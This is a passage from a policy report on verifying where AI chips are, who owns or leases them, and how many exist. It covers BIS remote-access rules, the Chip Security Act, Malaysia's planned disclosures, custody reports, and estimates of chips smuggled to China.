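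Like inspections that start from a declared list, challenges can't find undeclared chips, unless those chips report to the checker on their own.

### Who owns the chip that answered?

A signed answer does not show who has title to a chip, who has a lien on it or who is renting it. Fleet Intelligence collects dozens of details about each machine, including disk size, but its description of the machine has no field for an owner, lender or customer. A challenge would not detect a sale and leaseback, even though the chip's owner changes.

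The checker therefore needs a record of claims to interpret a repeated identity, which often has a lawful explanation:

| Where the same chip appears | Possible lawful explanation | What the record should show |
|---|---|---|
| An owner's list and a tenant's | One leases it to the other | The lease and its dates |
| Two cloud companies' lists | One rents capacity from the other | The contract between them |
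| Two lenders' lists | The second lender accepted a second lien | Both liens and their order |
| Two countries' registers | Someone moved it between reporting dates | Departure and arrival dates |

Proposed chip registries would hold part of this record. IAPS suggests recording each chip's identifier, buyer and place of deployment, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes a BIS registry of serial numbers and owners. A registry would also need to record liens to detect double pledging, and leases and rental contracts to show who can use the chips. Each party should confirm its own entry, because an operator could otherwise register itself as the owner.

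The registry must also connect the identity in a chip's certificate to the serial number in its loan papers. Nvidia can do this for its own chips. Server makers would have to add which rack each chip went into, because CoreWeave's lenders receive the serial numbers of racks.

### Security, privacy and foreign buyers

A chip can sign a challenge without giving the checker any control over the chip. IAPS describes location verification as a way for owners to prove claims about their chips, not as a way for others to monitor them without consent. This differs from adding hidden controls to chips, which Nvidia has strongly opposed, saying that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (Taipei Times, 2025). Anyone who discovered such a control could use it to attack customers.

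Buyers still have reason to worry that location checks might lead to stricter controls. The same IAPS study discusses disabling chips whose location nobody can verify. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who has promoted location checks, plans a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs. A chip that needs permission to run poses a much greater security risk than one that only reports its location.

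Regular challenges could also compromise a company's privacy by revealing how many chips it has and when it moves them. Nvidia's terms for its attestation services allow it to collect customers' internet addresses and certificates that uniquely identify their GPUs, though Nvidia promises to delete the data when it no longer needs them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls for rules on who may see such information and how they may use it.

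*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) offers a partial solution in which a protected chip could measure its own distance from landmarks, without identifying itself to them, and report only that it was in a permitted area. This would suit an export authority but would not detect double counting, because the checker needs to know whether two reports came from the same chip. Declarants could instead compare chip identities through private set intersection, revealing only the matches.

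Critics also fear that foreign customers would switch to other suppliers if they saw American chips as tracking devices, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that tracking could instead increase sales, because governments that could tell where chips were might not need to restrict exports to whole countries because of smuggling. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger probably depends on whether buyers get easier access to chips in return.

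### Is chip tracking feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives responded "yeah, of course we can do this" in private technical discussions, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He said they put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

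Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account needs corroboration, and other sources provide some. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop". Developers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is working on the technology. Two people with knowledge of Google's operations told Reuters in 2025 that the company already tracks the location of AI chips in its own data centers.

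The trade association has a better case that the technology is untested than that it is infeasible. Google can trust its own staff, and the prototypes do not show how a system would cope with thousands of operators, some of whom would try to cheat. Trade groups want a full technical review before any legal requirement. CAIS Action Fund objects to their demand for proof at global scale, because nobody can produce that proof without first deploying the system. A trial in a few countries, with independent experts trying to fake locations and extract keys, would give Congress better evidence than Foster's private conversations or the association's letter.

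## What must be reported about chips held abroad or by third parties?

A chip can authenticate itself, but people have to report who owns it, who has lent against it and who uses it. Governments have mostly asked for this information when hardware crosses a border. BIS's rule on remote access, in force since 19 November 2026, can also require a licence when a chip stays where it is but gets a new user. The reports required by the rule still omit lenders and most changes of ownership.

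### A licence or a monthly report

Anyone who sends advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence from BIS, which considers the risk of diversion in those countries high. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions involving only certain preapproved companies.

For the first five countries, the supplier doesn't need a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. In return, the supplier must report these shipments to BIS by the first business day of the following month. According to the National Law Review, each report must give:

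- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the export classification, product name and stock-keeping unit (a code shared by every unit of the same product)
- the TPP
- the quantity
- the date of the transaction

The first reports, on shipments made between 19 and 30 November, were due on 1 December. That same day, Malaysia's trade minister told Parliament that his government did not know who the importers were.

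These reports come from the supplier, so they are better evidence than a count by the company holding the chips. A cloud company that wanted to exaggerate its stock would need the supplier's help. But the supplier usually doesn't know what happens to the chips after delivery, so the reports don't cover it.

The exemption also depends on identifying an ultimate parent. This is easy when a cloud company owns all of a subsidiary, but harder when a trust or a group of investors owns the special-purpose company that buys the chips. Press reports disagree about which company is the buyer in SpaceX's lease.

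### What BIS would learn about the 10,000 chips

Suppose the cloud company in the Malaysian example is American, and a Taiwanese server maker ships 1,250 servers, with eight H100s in each, to the host's building. The server maker files the monthly report. Going by the list of required fields, it would probably treat the parties like this:

| Party | In the report? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Special-purpose company | Probably | It buys the servers |
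| Bank | Probably not | It lends to the buyer but doesn't buy or receive anything |
| Cloud company | Yes | It receives and runs the servers |
| Data center host | Perhaps only as an address | It looks after the servers for the cloud company |
| AI developer | Probably not | It uses the chips remotely and receives no hardware |

US export regulations define an end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses an item, but the AI developer uses the chips without ever receiving them. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires companies that apply to send certain chips to China to list some of the remote users. BIS could ask for the same information in the monthly reports.

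A leasing company would appear in the report to BIS if it bought the servers directly. If the cloud company bought them first and sold them to an investment fund six months later in a sale and leaseback, the report would list the cloud company as buyer, and BIS would have no record of the fund.

The listed fields don't include serial numbers, so it is easy to count a batch twice when it changes hands on the way. Suppose the server maker ships 1,250 servers to an American company's warehouse in Singapore in December, and that company sends them to another American company in Malaysia in January. BIS would receive two accurate reports of 1,250 servers with the same product code, and anyone who added them up would get 2,500. An analyst could link the two reports by the name of the company in the middle, as long as it had not mixed the servers with others of the same model. With serial numbers,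 the analyst could link them in seconds, even if the servers had been mixed.

Many later events would not lead to a new report at all. US regulations treat a change of end use or end user within a foreign country as a transfer, which can require a licence or a report in the same way as a shipment. On that definition, the likely results are:

| What happens after delivery | New report or licence? |
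|---|---|
| The owner pledges the chips to a second bank | No, because the user and the use stay the same |
| The cloud company sells the servers and leases them back | Probably not, for the same reason |
| The AI developer sublets computing power to another permitted customer | Probably not, because nobody new receives the hardware |
| Another company in Malaysia takes over the servers | Yes, a licence, or a report if the new company is American |
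| Someone moves the servers to Thailand | Yes, a licence, or a report if the recipient is American |
| A Chinese company starts renting a large share of the chips | Yes, a licence, if its use crosses the limits described below |

A lender most needs to know about a second pledge of the same chips. BIS has no particular reason to care about one, since a lien doesn't change who can use a chip until the lender seizes the hardware. Even a complete set of export reports is therefore not a record of who has rights in the chips.

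### The limit on remote access

The rule's limit of 12 million TPP for customers from China and other restricted places applies to data centers anywhere in the world. At 15,824 TPP per H100, it works out at:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

That is consistent with the usual figure of about 750. With eight chips per server, 94 servers would be under the limit and 95 would be over it. Newer hardware reaches the limit with fewer chips. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them are enough to cross it. A plan reported in March 2026 would give ByteDance the use of 36,000 B200s in Malaysia, which is more than 100 times the limit.

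BIS has lowered the limit on what companies can export without a licence as a low-volume order. According to WilmerHale, the limit was more than twice as high under the January 2025 rule, which BIS has now rescinded.

The limit covers only the part of a data center's computing power that the restricted companies receive. WilmerHale's account suggests that BIS adds together all such companies at a site, so two Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would put a data center over the limit. TPP measures how fast chips are, not how long they are used, and the law firms' summaries mention no minimum period. A Chinese company that rented 1,000 H100s for an hour a day would therefore seem to need a licence, while one that ran 700 all year might not.

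Linked data centers count as one, and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that a digital link is enough, even without a dedicated cable between the sites. This closes a loophole but makes the limit harder to check, because whether two sites share a workload depends on software that the cloud company controls. The hosts of the two buildings may not know about each other.

An older control may cover some customers who stay below 12 million TPP. BIS says in the text accompanying the new rule that this control has always covered exports made on behalf of a restricted company, including when the company remotely uses more than half of a data center's total computing power. In the earlier example, a Chinese company rented 700 H100s in each of three unlinked data centers. If each site has 1,000 H100s, the company uses 70% of the site's computing power and the supplier needs a licence.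 If each site has 2,000, the company uses 35% and neither test applies.

The 50% test gives operators a new reason to overstate their stock. An operator with 1,000 H100s could bring the Chinese company's share down to 47% by declaring 1,500. Under the 12 million TPP limit, an operator gains instead by understating what the restricted customers use. BIS would need a reliable count of all the chips at the site to apply the 50% test, and reliable rental contracts to apply the TPP limit.

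### Who has to know the customer?

According to WilmerHale, the licence requirement applies to anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, including a data center operator that had no part in importing the chips. American operators are not exempt from this part of the rule, even though shipments to them can be exempt from the five-country licence.

Suppliers must obtain information about how a foreign data center checks its customers, including whether people or companies from the restricted places directly or indirectly own or control any of those customers. Holland & Knight and WilmerHale say that if the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS will presume the exporter knew of a forbidden use. The National Law Review and A&O Shearman instead call a refusal a red flag that the exporter must resolve before going ahead. Either way, a host that says its contracts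 are confidential may find it hard to get more chips.

This part of the rule could produce much better information about remote users than the monthly reports do. But suppliers and data centers keep that information in their files, and BIS sees it only on request. Two suppliers to the same data center could hold different customer lists for years without anyone comparing them.

Data centers that already provide "significant" computing power to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. The rule doesn't define "significant", but WilmerHale and A&O Shearman think the 12 million TPP limit is a reasonable guide. The applications should give BIS its first systematic view of how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad, but they won't cover operators that end their Chinese contracts or don't disclose them.

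WilmerHale also doubts that BIS has the legal power to impose all of these rules. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was a service outside its export rules, because the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it this power, but Congress has not passed it. A court could therefore strike down the limit on remote access and leave the five-country licence and its monthly reports in place.

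### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia plans to make disclosure of GPU imports and electricity use a legal requirement. The Straits Times reports that the data center bill is due to reach Parliament in 2027, so some Malaysian operators will probably have to describe their Chinese customers to the US government before Malaysian law requires them to tell the Malaysian government. The trade ministry says it is still collecting customer information and does not yet have details of the operators' customers in China.

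The law should require each data center to report how many GPUs are in the building on a given date, whoever imported them, and to name the company that brought them. If data centers instead had to report how many GPUs they had imported, the host in the example could truthfully report zero, because the cloud company or a freight agent brought in the servers.

A count of imports would also become less accurate every year, because it would miss GPUs that a data center buys from another Malaysian company and still include GPUs that have broken or left the country.

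Limiting the plan to GPUs under US export controls makes sense if Malaysia's aim is to satisfy the US government, but it will make declarations harder to check against other evidence. If a site declares 5,000 controlled GPUs but uses enough electricity for 10,000, the extra power could be running Chinese-made AI chips, older GPUs or undeclared Nvidia ones, and the declaration would not help an inspector tell which.

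Royce Tan, the MBSB Research analyst who pointed out how little some hosts know about the chips' users, suggests that the government first set up a secure, confidential way for operators to report. That would help with hosts that have promised to keep their customers' identities secret. If a host doesn't know who uses the chips, the government will have to ask the cloud companies.

The Straits Times reported that Malaysia has asked Washington for a list of importers, which would let it create records in a public registry and watch whether equipment leaves again. BIS now has part of such a list in its licence applications and monthly reports. US export law generally keeps this information confidential but allows the government to release it in the national interest, and helping Malaysian customs officers catch smugglers seems a good reason to release it. But the list would contain little information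 about chips that arrived before 19 November. Malaysia would have to trace those through manufacturers' sales records or count them in the data centers.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the U.S. Congress in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips sent abroad, to allow reliable checks on whether they have gone to a forbidden country. It would apply to chips controlled by American law wherever they are abroad.

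The original bill did not give examples of a mechanism. A July 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee added a list, and a later version came from Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which the Republican congressman offered as an addition to the House's annual defence bill in June. The department could accept any of these:

- periodic audits or inventories at the place where the buyer has approval to keep the chips
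- periodic attestations by a company that all the chips are accounted for
- location checks that use a trusted landmark computer
- other methods that show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

An attestation in this bill is a statement by a company, not a message signed by a chip. The company must be American, a subsidiary of an American company, or one that the Commerce Secretary considers reliable. An American company must also certify that it keeps secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. This option would cost little for a large cloud company that guards its own buildings. It is also the weakest evidence on the list, because it comes from the company that holds the chips. In the Malaysian example, the American cloud company could attest to 10,000 chips without any outsider visiting the building.

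The June text keeps the word "periodic", so Rehman's objection that such audits could be predictable still applies. The text also lets the department set different requirements for different regions and companies. The department could therefore require unannounced audits of a new cloud company in Malaysia and accept attestations from an established one in Norway.

#### The deadlines and the optional record

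The department would have 210 days after the bill became law to report to Congress on which mechanisms it planned to use, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to issue the final ones. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the final regulations would be due by the end of 2027. Rehman points out that the original bill allowed 180 days, and that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment. These are maximum periods, so the department could move faster.

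Some of the duties became weaker between March and June 2026. The March text, which Rehman quotes, required the final regulations to make companies tell BIS when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be. Under the June text, the regulations "may include" this duty. Without it, a cloud company that couldn't find 500 chips during an audit would have no obligation under this law to report that, which would defeat much of the purpose of the audit.

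The bill would also allow the department to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current end user. For this record, the department could demand information from anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security, distribution or export. "Physical security" probably covers data center hosts, but the list doesn't clearly cover a bank that only lends money. The department could verify who owns a chip, though the bill doesn't list ownership as part of the record.

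Rehman thinks the record should be compulsory, partly because it could later help to verify a treaty. It would be useful for that, but it would have two large gaps. The bill exempts chips inside the United States, where much of the world's AI computing power is. It also applies only when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so a chip already abroad could stay off the record as long as nobody moved it.

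Industry won several other limits. The department can't use the bill to require a kill switch, or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. The Commerce Secretary could also waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and certain other conditions were met. The Secretary would first have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed analysis.

#### Has it passed?

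Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act by 4 December 2026, but it was close. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by 42 votes to 0 in March, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). The Senate then added the bill to its version of the defence bill. As of November, the Trump administration had not endorsed it or the two other chip bills that accompanied it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

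Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to attach all three to the final defence bill. Her sources said the texts had changed very little in negotiations. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law. But in 2025 Nvidia led a successful campaign to remove a different chip bill from the defence package.

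The AI Overwatch Act, one of the other two bills, contains provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies. Depending on its final wording, it could settle some doubts about whether BIS has the power to enforce its November rule.

On 30 November, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which had been optional. Nvidia will then have these customers' chip serial numbers, which are missing from BIS's monthly reports. Eastland writes that the software can track chips' locations for US government audits. Nvidia can refuse to sell more chips to a neocloud that doesn't comply, but this would do little to deter one that already has all the chips it wants. The announcement also doesn't cover the largest cloud companies, which hold far more chips.

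### The American reporting requirement of 2023

The United States once planned to collect reports on large groups of chips at home. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that told the Commerce Department to require companies to report large computing clusters, including their location and total computing power. Until the department set its own threshold, the order covered clusters in a single data center that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second and met a minimum speed for connections between machines.

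The order's reporting threshold equals about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits or half as many at 8 bits, and the order did not specify a bit length. Few clusters were that large in 2023. Under this requirement, the government would have learned about a handful of the biggest sites but nothing about a company with 20 smaller ones.

It also risked double counting. The duty fell on anyone who would "acquire, develop, or possess" such a cluster. In an American version of the Malaysian example, scaled up to 110,000 chips, the special-purpose company acquires the cluster, the cloud company develops it and the host possesses it, so all three might have reported it. The government could have spotted the duplicates from their shared address, unless it only added up the totals.

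BIS proposed detailed rules in September 2024 that would have required quarterly reports. It had not finalized them when President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

### A custody report that would expose double counting

None of these schemes brings a chip's identity, location, owner, lender and user together in one place. A custody report could do so. It would list the chips in a building on a given date and everyone with a stake in them. For one server in the Malaysian example, it might look like this:

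| Field | Example | Problem it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identifiers, and the server or rack that holds them | Eight GPUs in server 417 | One chip on two lists |
| Date and time | 31 December, midnight UTC | Chips that move between two reports |
| Location | A building in Johor | One chip declared in two places |
| Title holder and ultimate parent | The special-purpose company | Two companies that claim the same chip |
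| Liens, in order of priority | The bank, first | Double pledging |
| Operator and custodian | The cloud company and the host | Chips that nobody is looking after |
| Leases and rentals, with dates | The AI developer, until June 2029 | One chip declared by both its owner and its user |
| Condition | Running | Boxed or broken chips declared as working |
| Latest check | The chips signed a challenge on 30 December | Entries that rest on the company's word |

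A checker would merge all the reports by chip identifier and look for contradictions. At any moment a chip has one location and one title holder, or one group of joint owners. If two reports give different locations or title holders for the same chip at the same time, at least one report is wrong. A chip can lawfully have several liens, but then every lender's records should list all the lenders in the same order.

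North and South, the two special-purpose companies that pledged some of the same servers, would immediately fail the check. The merged records would show two title holders for each of the 4,000 chips in the shared servers, and each bank would believe that it had the first lien. An honest borrower with two loans on the same servers would pass, because both reports would list both banks, one with the first lien and the other with the second.

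Customers' use has to be checked differently, because a cloud company may move a customer's work between servers many times a day and can't always say which chips the customer used. It can report chip-hours instead. If the customers of 10,000 chips together claim 300,000 chip-hours a day, when only 240,000 are available, they must be counting some hours twice or using undeclared chips.

The operator is the best party to file the report, because it is the most likely to know where the chips are and who rents them. The owner, lenders and host should each confirm the entries about them directly with whoever receives the report. When one company fills several of these roles, as SpaceX does, the operator should state this in the report, because fewer outsiders will have confirmed the entries.

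Reports must also cover changes. A new owner, lien, operator or location could require an update within a few days, while customers' use could be reported at the end of the month. To stop companies from arranging their servers for the reporting date, the authority could pick a past date at random and ask for a record of the stock on that day. An operator that keeps proper logs could answer easily.

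A full set of these reports would be highly sensitive, because thieves could use the addresses and competitors could use the customer lists. Each reader should see only what it needs. For example, a lender could see title and liens, while an export authority could see locations and customers. The body that merges the reports would need either full access or a method such as private set intersection to match records without seeing all of them.

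The merged list has to be compared with manufacturers' sales to find chips that nobody reported. Every chip sold should appear in a custody report or have a record of its destruction. Adding serial numbers to BIS's monthly reports would be an easy first step, because server makers already record them. A shipment of 1,250 servers would need 1,250 extra lines in a file, or 11,250 if the supplier also listed each GPU. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

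## What can outsiders work out when no independent check is allowed?

Suppose a data center host in Johor declares 10,000 AI chips and lets nobody in to count them. It would declare 10,000 whether it still had them all or had secretly sold 2,000 to a forbidden buyer, so a reader who thought there was a one-in-ten chance of a secret sale before the declaration should think the same afterwards.

Outsiders can learn little from a host's refusal to admit inspectors, since honest hosts also refuse inspections to protect their customers' secrets. Penalties for lying help only if a liar might be caught. To learn more, outsiders need evidence that the declarant doesn't control, such as chipmakers' accounts, electricity use, and customs and tax records.

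### Incentives behind the published figures

A figure deserves more trust if publishing it goes against the publisher's interest. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had about 2.5 million of its Trainium2 chips. A month later Amazon told investors it had just over 1.4 million. A company that wants to impress investors gains nothing by correcting an estimate downwards, so the lower figure is fairly credible even though nobody outside Amazon counted the chips.

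The US Commerce Department's figure for Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, deserves more caution. The department said Huawei would make only 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025, while Epoch AI's best estimate is about 800,000. The department runs the export controls meant to hold Huawei back, so it has an interest in a low figure. But Epoch AI suggests the gap may instead arise because the department counted only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain.

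People who own hardware they are not supposed to have usually don't disclose it. US Federal Reserve staff (2026) therefore treat data on China's computing power as a lower bound. They also left China out of a chart of planned expansion because they had too little information. American companies announce their projects years ahead, so a simple comparison of public figures would exaggerate the American lead.

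### The material balance

A material balance, such as the one for Megaspeed's imports, can also test a company's yearly declaration. Suppose a cloud company starts the year with 20,000 chips, buys 12,000, resells 3,000 and retires 1,000. It should end the year with:

20,000 + 12,000 − 3,000 − 1,000 = 28,000

A declaration of 26,500 chips would leave 1,500 unexplained. Nuclear inspectors call such a difference "material unaccounted for". It can come from theft, diversion or a mistake in any of the five numbers.

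An outsider usually has to estimate some of those numbers. Say the company spent $360 million on chips at $30,000 each, so it bought 12,000. An outsider who sees the total in the company's accounts but assumes a price of $33,000 would estimate only about 10,900 chips, and the unexplained difference would shrink from 1,500 to about 400. Assuming $27,000 would give about 13,300 chips and a difference of about 2,800. A 10% error in the price can therefore hide most of a real diversion or make it look almost twice as large.

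A company can also easily hide a sale by listing the chips as scrapped. If chips fail at about 0.45% a year, the rate in the group of GPUs mentioned earlier, about 90 chips in a stock of 20,000 would fail each year. A company that retires 1,000 in a year may be replacing old models, but it should be able to say where the chips went.

Delivery lags can look just like diversion. If the outsider counts purchases when the company pays and stock when the chips are running, chips that are still in transit or without power will seem to be missing. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave owned about 520,000 GPUs at the end of 2025 but was running only about 497,000 of them, so an outsider counting this way would find about 23,000 missing even though none had been stolen.

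Repeating the balance helps because a single late delivery shows up in the next period's count, while a diverted chip stays missing. But in a growing industry, more chips are waiting to be installed at each count than at the one before. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If sales had always grown that fast and every chip took one quarter to install, about 20% of all the computing power ever sold would be waiting at any time, and a diverter could hide a lot of hardware in that gap.

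Leases don't change the physical balance. If the cloud company sells 5,000 of its 28,000 chips to an investment fund and leases them back, the buildings still contain 28,000, but an outsider who tracks legal ownership will see the company's stock fall to 23,000. Drawing up the balance for a building or a country is safer, because chips then count as leaving only when someone moves them out.

Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, publishes enough information for outsiders to roughly compare the chips it makes with the chips it sells. Its annual report gives 127,673 chips made in 2025 and 117,436 sold, so its unsold stock should have grown by about 10,000. The growth rates in the same report imply that in 2024 it made about 25,000 and sold about 39,000. Epoch AI attributes the difference of about 14,000 to small, cheap chips for use outside data centers. But if both 2024 figures cover all of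 Cambricon's products, as the 2025 figures do, the extra chips sold may instead have been left over from earlier years.

### Counting chips from sales revenue

Most chipmakers don't publish unit sales, so Epoch AI works them out from revenue. For Nvidia, it does this in three steps:

1. It takes Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware each quarter. Nvidia reported $102.3 billion of computing revenue for the year to January 2025, nearly all of it from hardware.
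2. It divides the revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia tells investors about each model's share.
3. It divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price.

Estimates of chip numbers based on revenue depend heavily on the assumed price. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's revenue from Hopper chips outside China at about $126 billion through October 2025. That is 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each or 5 million at $25,000, a difference of 800,000, which is more than CoreWeave's whole stock.

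Epoch AI's model can be checked against Jensen Huang's shipment figures. The model estimated 4.3 million Hopper chips, compared with Huang's 4 million, and 2.54 million Blackwells, compared with his 3 million. These differences nearly cancel out, so the model's combined total is about 2% lower than Huang's. Epoch AI may have credited some revenue to the wrong chip generation.

Google's TPUs are harder to count because Google buys them through Broadcom and doesn't disclose how many. Epoch AI estimates how much of Broadcom's custom AI chip revenue comes from Google, then estimates the price per chip from the cost of the parts and Broadcom's profit margin. It estimates that the newest model in its data, the TPUv7, costs about $12,000, while one research firm estimates $8,000. The lower price would mean 50% more chips for the same revenue.

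According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the high end of most of its 90% intervals is about twice the low end. The estimates also don't subtract retired chips. This has little effect on a world total, because most chips are new, but it could badly distort the count for an old data center.

Total sales limit how many chips all holders together can declare, but they are much weaker evidence about any one holder. If a company with 10,000 chips declared 15,000, the extra 5,000 would fall within the margin of error for the world total.

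### How many chips have smugglers taken to China?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Epoch AI made two estimates and combined them. The first starts from alleged diversions in 2024 and 2025 totaling about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro indictment and the Megaspeed case account for nearly 90% of that computing power. For Megaspeed, Epoch AI uses the difference between the 136,000 GPUs the company imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia reportedly catalogued at its sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of those chips went to China.

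Epoch AI then reduces the total for false or exaggerated allegations and increases it for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that about 25% of smuggling has been detected, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible (a note in the same report gives 10% to 60%). This assumption affects the estimate more than any individual case does. If 150,000 H100-equivalents really reached China in the known cases, a detection rate of 10% implies a total of 1.5 million, while 80% implies fewer than 190,000. Epoch AI based its assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not be a good guide to chip smuggling.

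The second estimate starts from the black market in China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells, then adds an estimate for buyers who smuggle chips themselves. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. These figures come largely from journalists who talked to sellers and from an earlier model by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

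The diversion method gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the resale method about 700,000. Epoch AI averages thousands of simulated results from the two, giving more weight to the diversion method. Averaging narrows the interval, which is reasonable only if the two methods go wrong for different reasons. Five cases appear on both lists, and both methods rely heavily on press reports, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

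Two earlier estimates are lower. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) announced an estimate for 2024, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter about China and technology, extended it through 2025. Epoch AI compares the medians and 90% intervals:

| Estimate | Period | Smuggled chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 |
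| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 378,000 (191,000–1.01 million) | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 (211,000–1.09 million) | 663,000 |

The estimates differ more in computing power than in the number of chips because Epoch AI assumes smugglers moved newer chips. Their rough agreement only weakly confirms them, since ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale model from CNAS.

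ChinaTalk also tried a more independent check on China's total computing power, including what Chinese companies use through Western cloud services. One analyst added up the supply and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague estimated how much computing power China's AI work would need and got about 2.8 million. ChinaTalk says the two didn't share their results until both had finished. The colleague warned that both estimates could still be wrong. Even if the total is right, it doesn't show how much of the hardware was smuggled.

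After Epoch AI published its estimate, The Information reported a larger allegation, that a network linked to Megaspeed helped move about 240,000 chips worth at least $7.5 billion to China, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. Reuters could not verify the report. The report covers H100s, H200s and some A100s, while the Megaspeed chips in Epoch AI's list are mostly Blackwells, so the two may concern different hardware. Even if the report is true, adding 240,000 to Epoch AI's total would be wrong, because the total already allows for large undiscovered cases.

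### Counting chips by their electricity use

An H100 uses about 1.3 kilowatts at full load, including its share of the server around it. Cooling and other building systems might add 30%. If a data center draws 30 megawatts, the number of H100s it could be running at full load is:

30,000 kW ÷ (1.3 kW × 1.3) ≈ 18,000

But servers rarely run at full power all the time. If they average 60% of their maximum, the same 30 megawatts could support about 30,000. The answer also depends on the other equipment and on the model of chip:

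| Assumption | Chips that 30 MW could support |
|---|---|
| H100s at full load | 18,000 |
| H100s at 60% load | 30,000 |
| H100s at full load, with networking and storage | 16,000 |
| B200s at full load, with networking and storage | 11,000 |

The last two rows use Epoch AI's figures of 1,472 watts for an H100 and 2,080 for a B200. The 11,000 B200s would have the computing power of about 28,000 H100s, so the row with the fewest chips represents nearly the most computing power.

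Outsiders can learn more from power readings when they know what is in the building. CoreWeave disclosed both its GPU count and its power capacity for 2023 and 2024, and Epoch AI used the increases to calculate the 1,472 watts per GPU. For 2025 CoreWeave gave only its power capacity, so Epoch AI estimated the number of GPUs from that. At typical rental prices, those GPUs would have earned about $4.9 billion, close to the $5.1 billion in revenue that CoreWeave reported. This is good evidence that CoreWeave's figures are consistent with one another, but the check is not fully independent because most of the data behind it came from CoreWeave.

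Even an accurate power figure leaves a wide range of estimates for computing capacity. OpenAI disclosed that it was using about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts this to 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million.

Power data are most useful for ruling out large exaggerations. If the operator of the 30-megawatt site claimed to be running 50,000 H100s there, the servers could average only about 35% of their maximum power, so many would have to be idle or missing. A site with a 30-megawatt grid connection and no generators of its own can't run 50,000 H100s at full load. But removing 1,000 of 18,000 busy chips would cut the site's power use by less than 6%, and a drop that small could easily come from customers having less work that week.

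Malaysia hopes that its planned disclosures of GPU imports and electricity use will help it find smugglers. Johari Abdul Ghani, the trade minister, has acknowledged that some companies rented data center space there so they could import GPUs legally and then ship them abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* argues that outsiders can't calculate an exact GPU count from power data without knowing the servers' configuration and the building's overhead, and that GPUs may stay switched off for a long time after they are imported. Those are good reasons to use the data only to choose which sites to inspect, such as an empty building whose tenant has imported 10,000 GPUs.

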